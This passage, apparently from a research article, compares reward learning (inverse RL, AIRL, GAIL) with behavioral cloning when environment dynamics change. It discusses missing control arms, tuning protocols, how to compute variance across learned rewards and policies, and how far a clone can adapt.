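| Inverse reinforcement learning | One environment | Yes | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One environment | Yes | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | Several | No | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | All ten in turn | Yes | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Learner's choice among the ten | Yes | 2.86 | 12.63 |

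With demonstrations from one environment, cloning beat both reward learners, even though they trained a new policy for every test environment and cloning didn't. The standard errors were at most 0.42, so seed noise can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave part of the reward undetermined, and a policy optimized for the wrong reward can do worse than one copied from the demonstrations. The learned rewards could depend on both state and action. A state-only reward might have transferred better, but the experiments didn't include one.

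With demonstrations from several environments, reward learning clearly beat the clone on the even sets, but much of this advantage may come from variety in the data. RIME, which uses a single policy in every environment, closed 83% of the gap between cloning and the best reward learner. On the uneven sets, RIME did worse than cloning, and reward learning gained a clear lead only when it selected its environments well. The comparison lacks an obvious control, a clone trained on demonstrations from all ten environments.

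Other recent work either leaves cloning out or uses a weak version. *ConTraIRL* (2026), which changes both the dynamics and the goal, compares its method with three others, none of them cloning. The "BC" policy in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) acts at random in every state the expert didn't visit. A trained network would at least choose actions similar to those in nearby states.

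### The missing control arms

A fair test has to separate the benefit of the learned reward from the benefit of practice in the new environment. It could include these arms:

| Policy | Training in the new environment | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned clone | None | Shows how much the change hurts a copied policy |
| Tuned clone | Reinforcement learning on the old learned reward | Shows whether the old skill is a useful starting point |
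| New policy | Reinforcement learning on the old learned reward | The usual transfer test |
| New policy | Reinforcement learning on a constant reward | Shows how far practice alone can go |
| New policy | Fresh adversarial imitation of the old recordings | Shows whether the old reward adds anything to the recordings |
| New policy | Reinforcement learning on the true reward | Shows what the training algorithm can achieve |

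The constant reward matters most on robots whose episodes end when they fall. There, an agent can beat a clone just by staying upright, as in Kostrikov and colleagues' test on Hopper. Suppose that on a changed robot an unchanged clone scores 0.3, an agent trained on a constant reward scores 0.5, and an agent trained on the learned reward scores 0.8. The reward learner leads the clone by 0.5, but 0.2 of that lead can be gained without demonstrations.

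Giving a clone the same interaction is harder, because cloning has no reward to learn from. The clone could explore the new environment and learn an inverse model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. The model can then label the expert's old sequence of states with new actions, and the clone trains on the relabeled sequence. Behavioral cloning from observation, one of the methods in the Labyrinth comparison, uses this idea. This approach could work for a robot with weaker motors, but not for the damaged Ant, which can't pass through the old sequence of postures. DAgger is another option if the expert can demonstrate in the new environment.

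Training on the true reward gives a useful reference but not a strict upper limit. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, training on a reward learned from comparisons gave −5.04 in the new maze, better than the −6.59 from training on the true reward. A learned reward can be easier to train on, and some of the difference may be chance.

### Settings from the old or the new environment

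Choosing hyperparameters by environment return is an even bigger problem in a transfer test, because a user who had the true reward in the new environment could often train a policy on that reward directly.

The choice affects both stages of reward transfer, because the reward learner and the algorithm that trains the new policy each have their own settings. A strict protocol would fix these settings and the clone's in the old environment, then run each method in the new environment without changing them. If a method needs tuning after the change, researchers could tune it on one set of changed environments and run the final test on another.

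Labyrinth has separate validation and test layouts. IUPE trained on neither, but succeeded on 21% of the validation layouts and only 5% of the test layouts. With 100 layouts in each group, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Choosing a checkpoint or setting by validation success would raise the validation figure but not the test figure, so a transfer study that reports results only on the environments it used for tuning can be far too optimistic.

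### Learned rewards and repeated training

Reward transfer has two sources of seed noise. One run of reward learning may produce a better reward than another, and two policies trained on the same reward may also differ. With R learned rewards and P new policies trained on each, the variance of the average score is

σ_r²/R + σ_p²/(RP),

where σ_r is the standard deviation between rewards and σ_p the standard deviation between policies trained on the same reward. More policies per reward reduce only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.2, ten trained policies can give very different precision:

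| Learned rewards | Policies per reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 |

The usual formula also understates the standard error for the design in the first row. All ten policies share one reward, so their scores vary only by σ_p, and the formula gives 0.2/√10, or 0.06, which is less than a third of the true value.

In the rerun of the maze test, the researchers trained AIRL with five seeds, kept the reward from the seed with the highest true return, and trained nine policies on it. They describe this selection as a bias in AIRL's favor, but it may not have been, because McKinney and colleagues found that a higher return for the original policy can go with a worse reward. The very low AIRL scores might therefore come from one unlucky reward. Training nine policies on the same reward doesn't rule this out. Neither Fu and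 colleagues nor Qureshi and colleagues report whether their five runs used five learned rewards or one.

McKinney and colleagues used a better design, with ten learned rewards and five policies for each. If both standard deviations were 0.2, the standard error would be 0.07, but treating the 50 policies as independent would give 0.04. Averaging the five policies for each reward and analyzing the ten averages avoids this mistake. A bootstrap must also draw whole rewards with all their policies, rather than policies one by one.

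Training several policies per reward can still make sense when rewards are expensive. If learning a reward costs c_r and training a policy on it costs c_p, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from about

P = (σ_p/σ_r) · √(c_r/c_p).

If the standard deviations are equal and a reward takes four times as much compute to learn as a policy, P is 2. Estimating the two kinds of variation separately also requires at least two policies per reward.

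The changed environments add a third source of variation. Running a hundred seeds on an Ant without front legs doesn't show how a method would perform on an Ant with a heavier body or a slippery floor. Sapora and colleagues test ten variants per robot, and Villin and colleagues test 1,000 environments. Both improve on the earlier papers, which used a single changed version of each task.

### What tuning can't give a clone

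Better tuning can bring a clone closer to the expert, but even a perfect clone only reproduces the expert's policy for the old environment. Researchers can therefore find out how much tuning could help by running that policy, unchanged, in the new environment. In the maze, policies trained for the old layout run into the moved wall, so a better clone would fail there too.

A learned reward can guide behavior that nobody demonstrated. On the damaged Ant, AIRL's agent learned to turn its body and crawl forward on its two back legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that must drive on city streets after learning from drivers on a closed test track. It calls inverse reinforcement learning crucial for such cases because the car can retrain on the learned reward under the new conditions.

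Cloning can handle some changes without new demonstrations if the policy can observe what has changed and its training data was varied enough. The better-trained clones in Labyrinth partly managed this. But cloning has no comparable way to learn about a disabled leg that it has never controlled. Reward learning can learn this if the demonstrations determine the reward well enough, the finished reward can train a new policy, and the agent has somewhere to practice.
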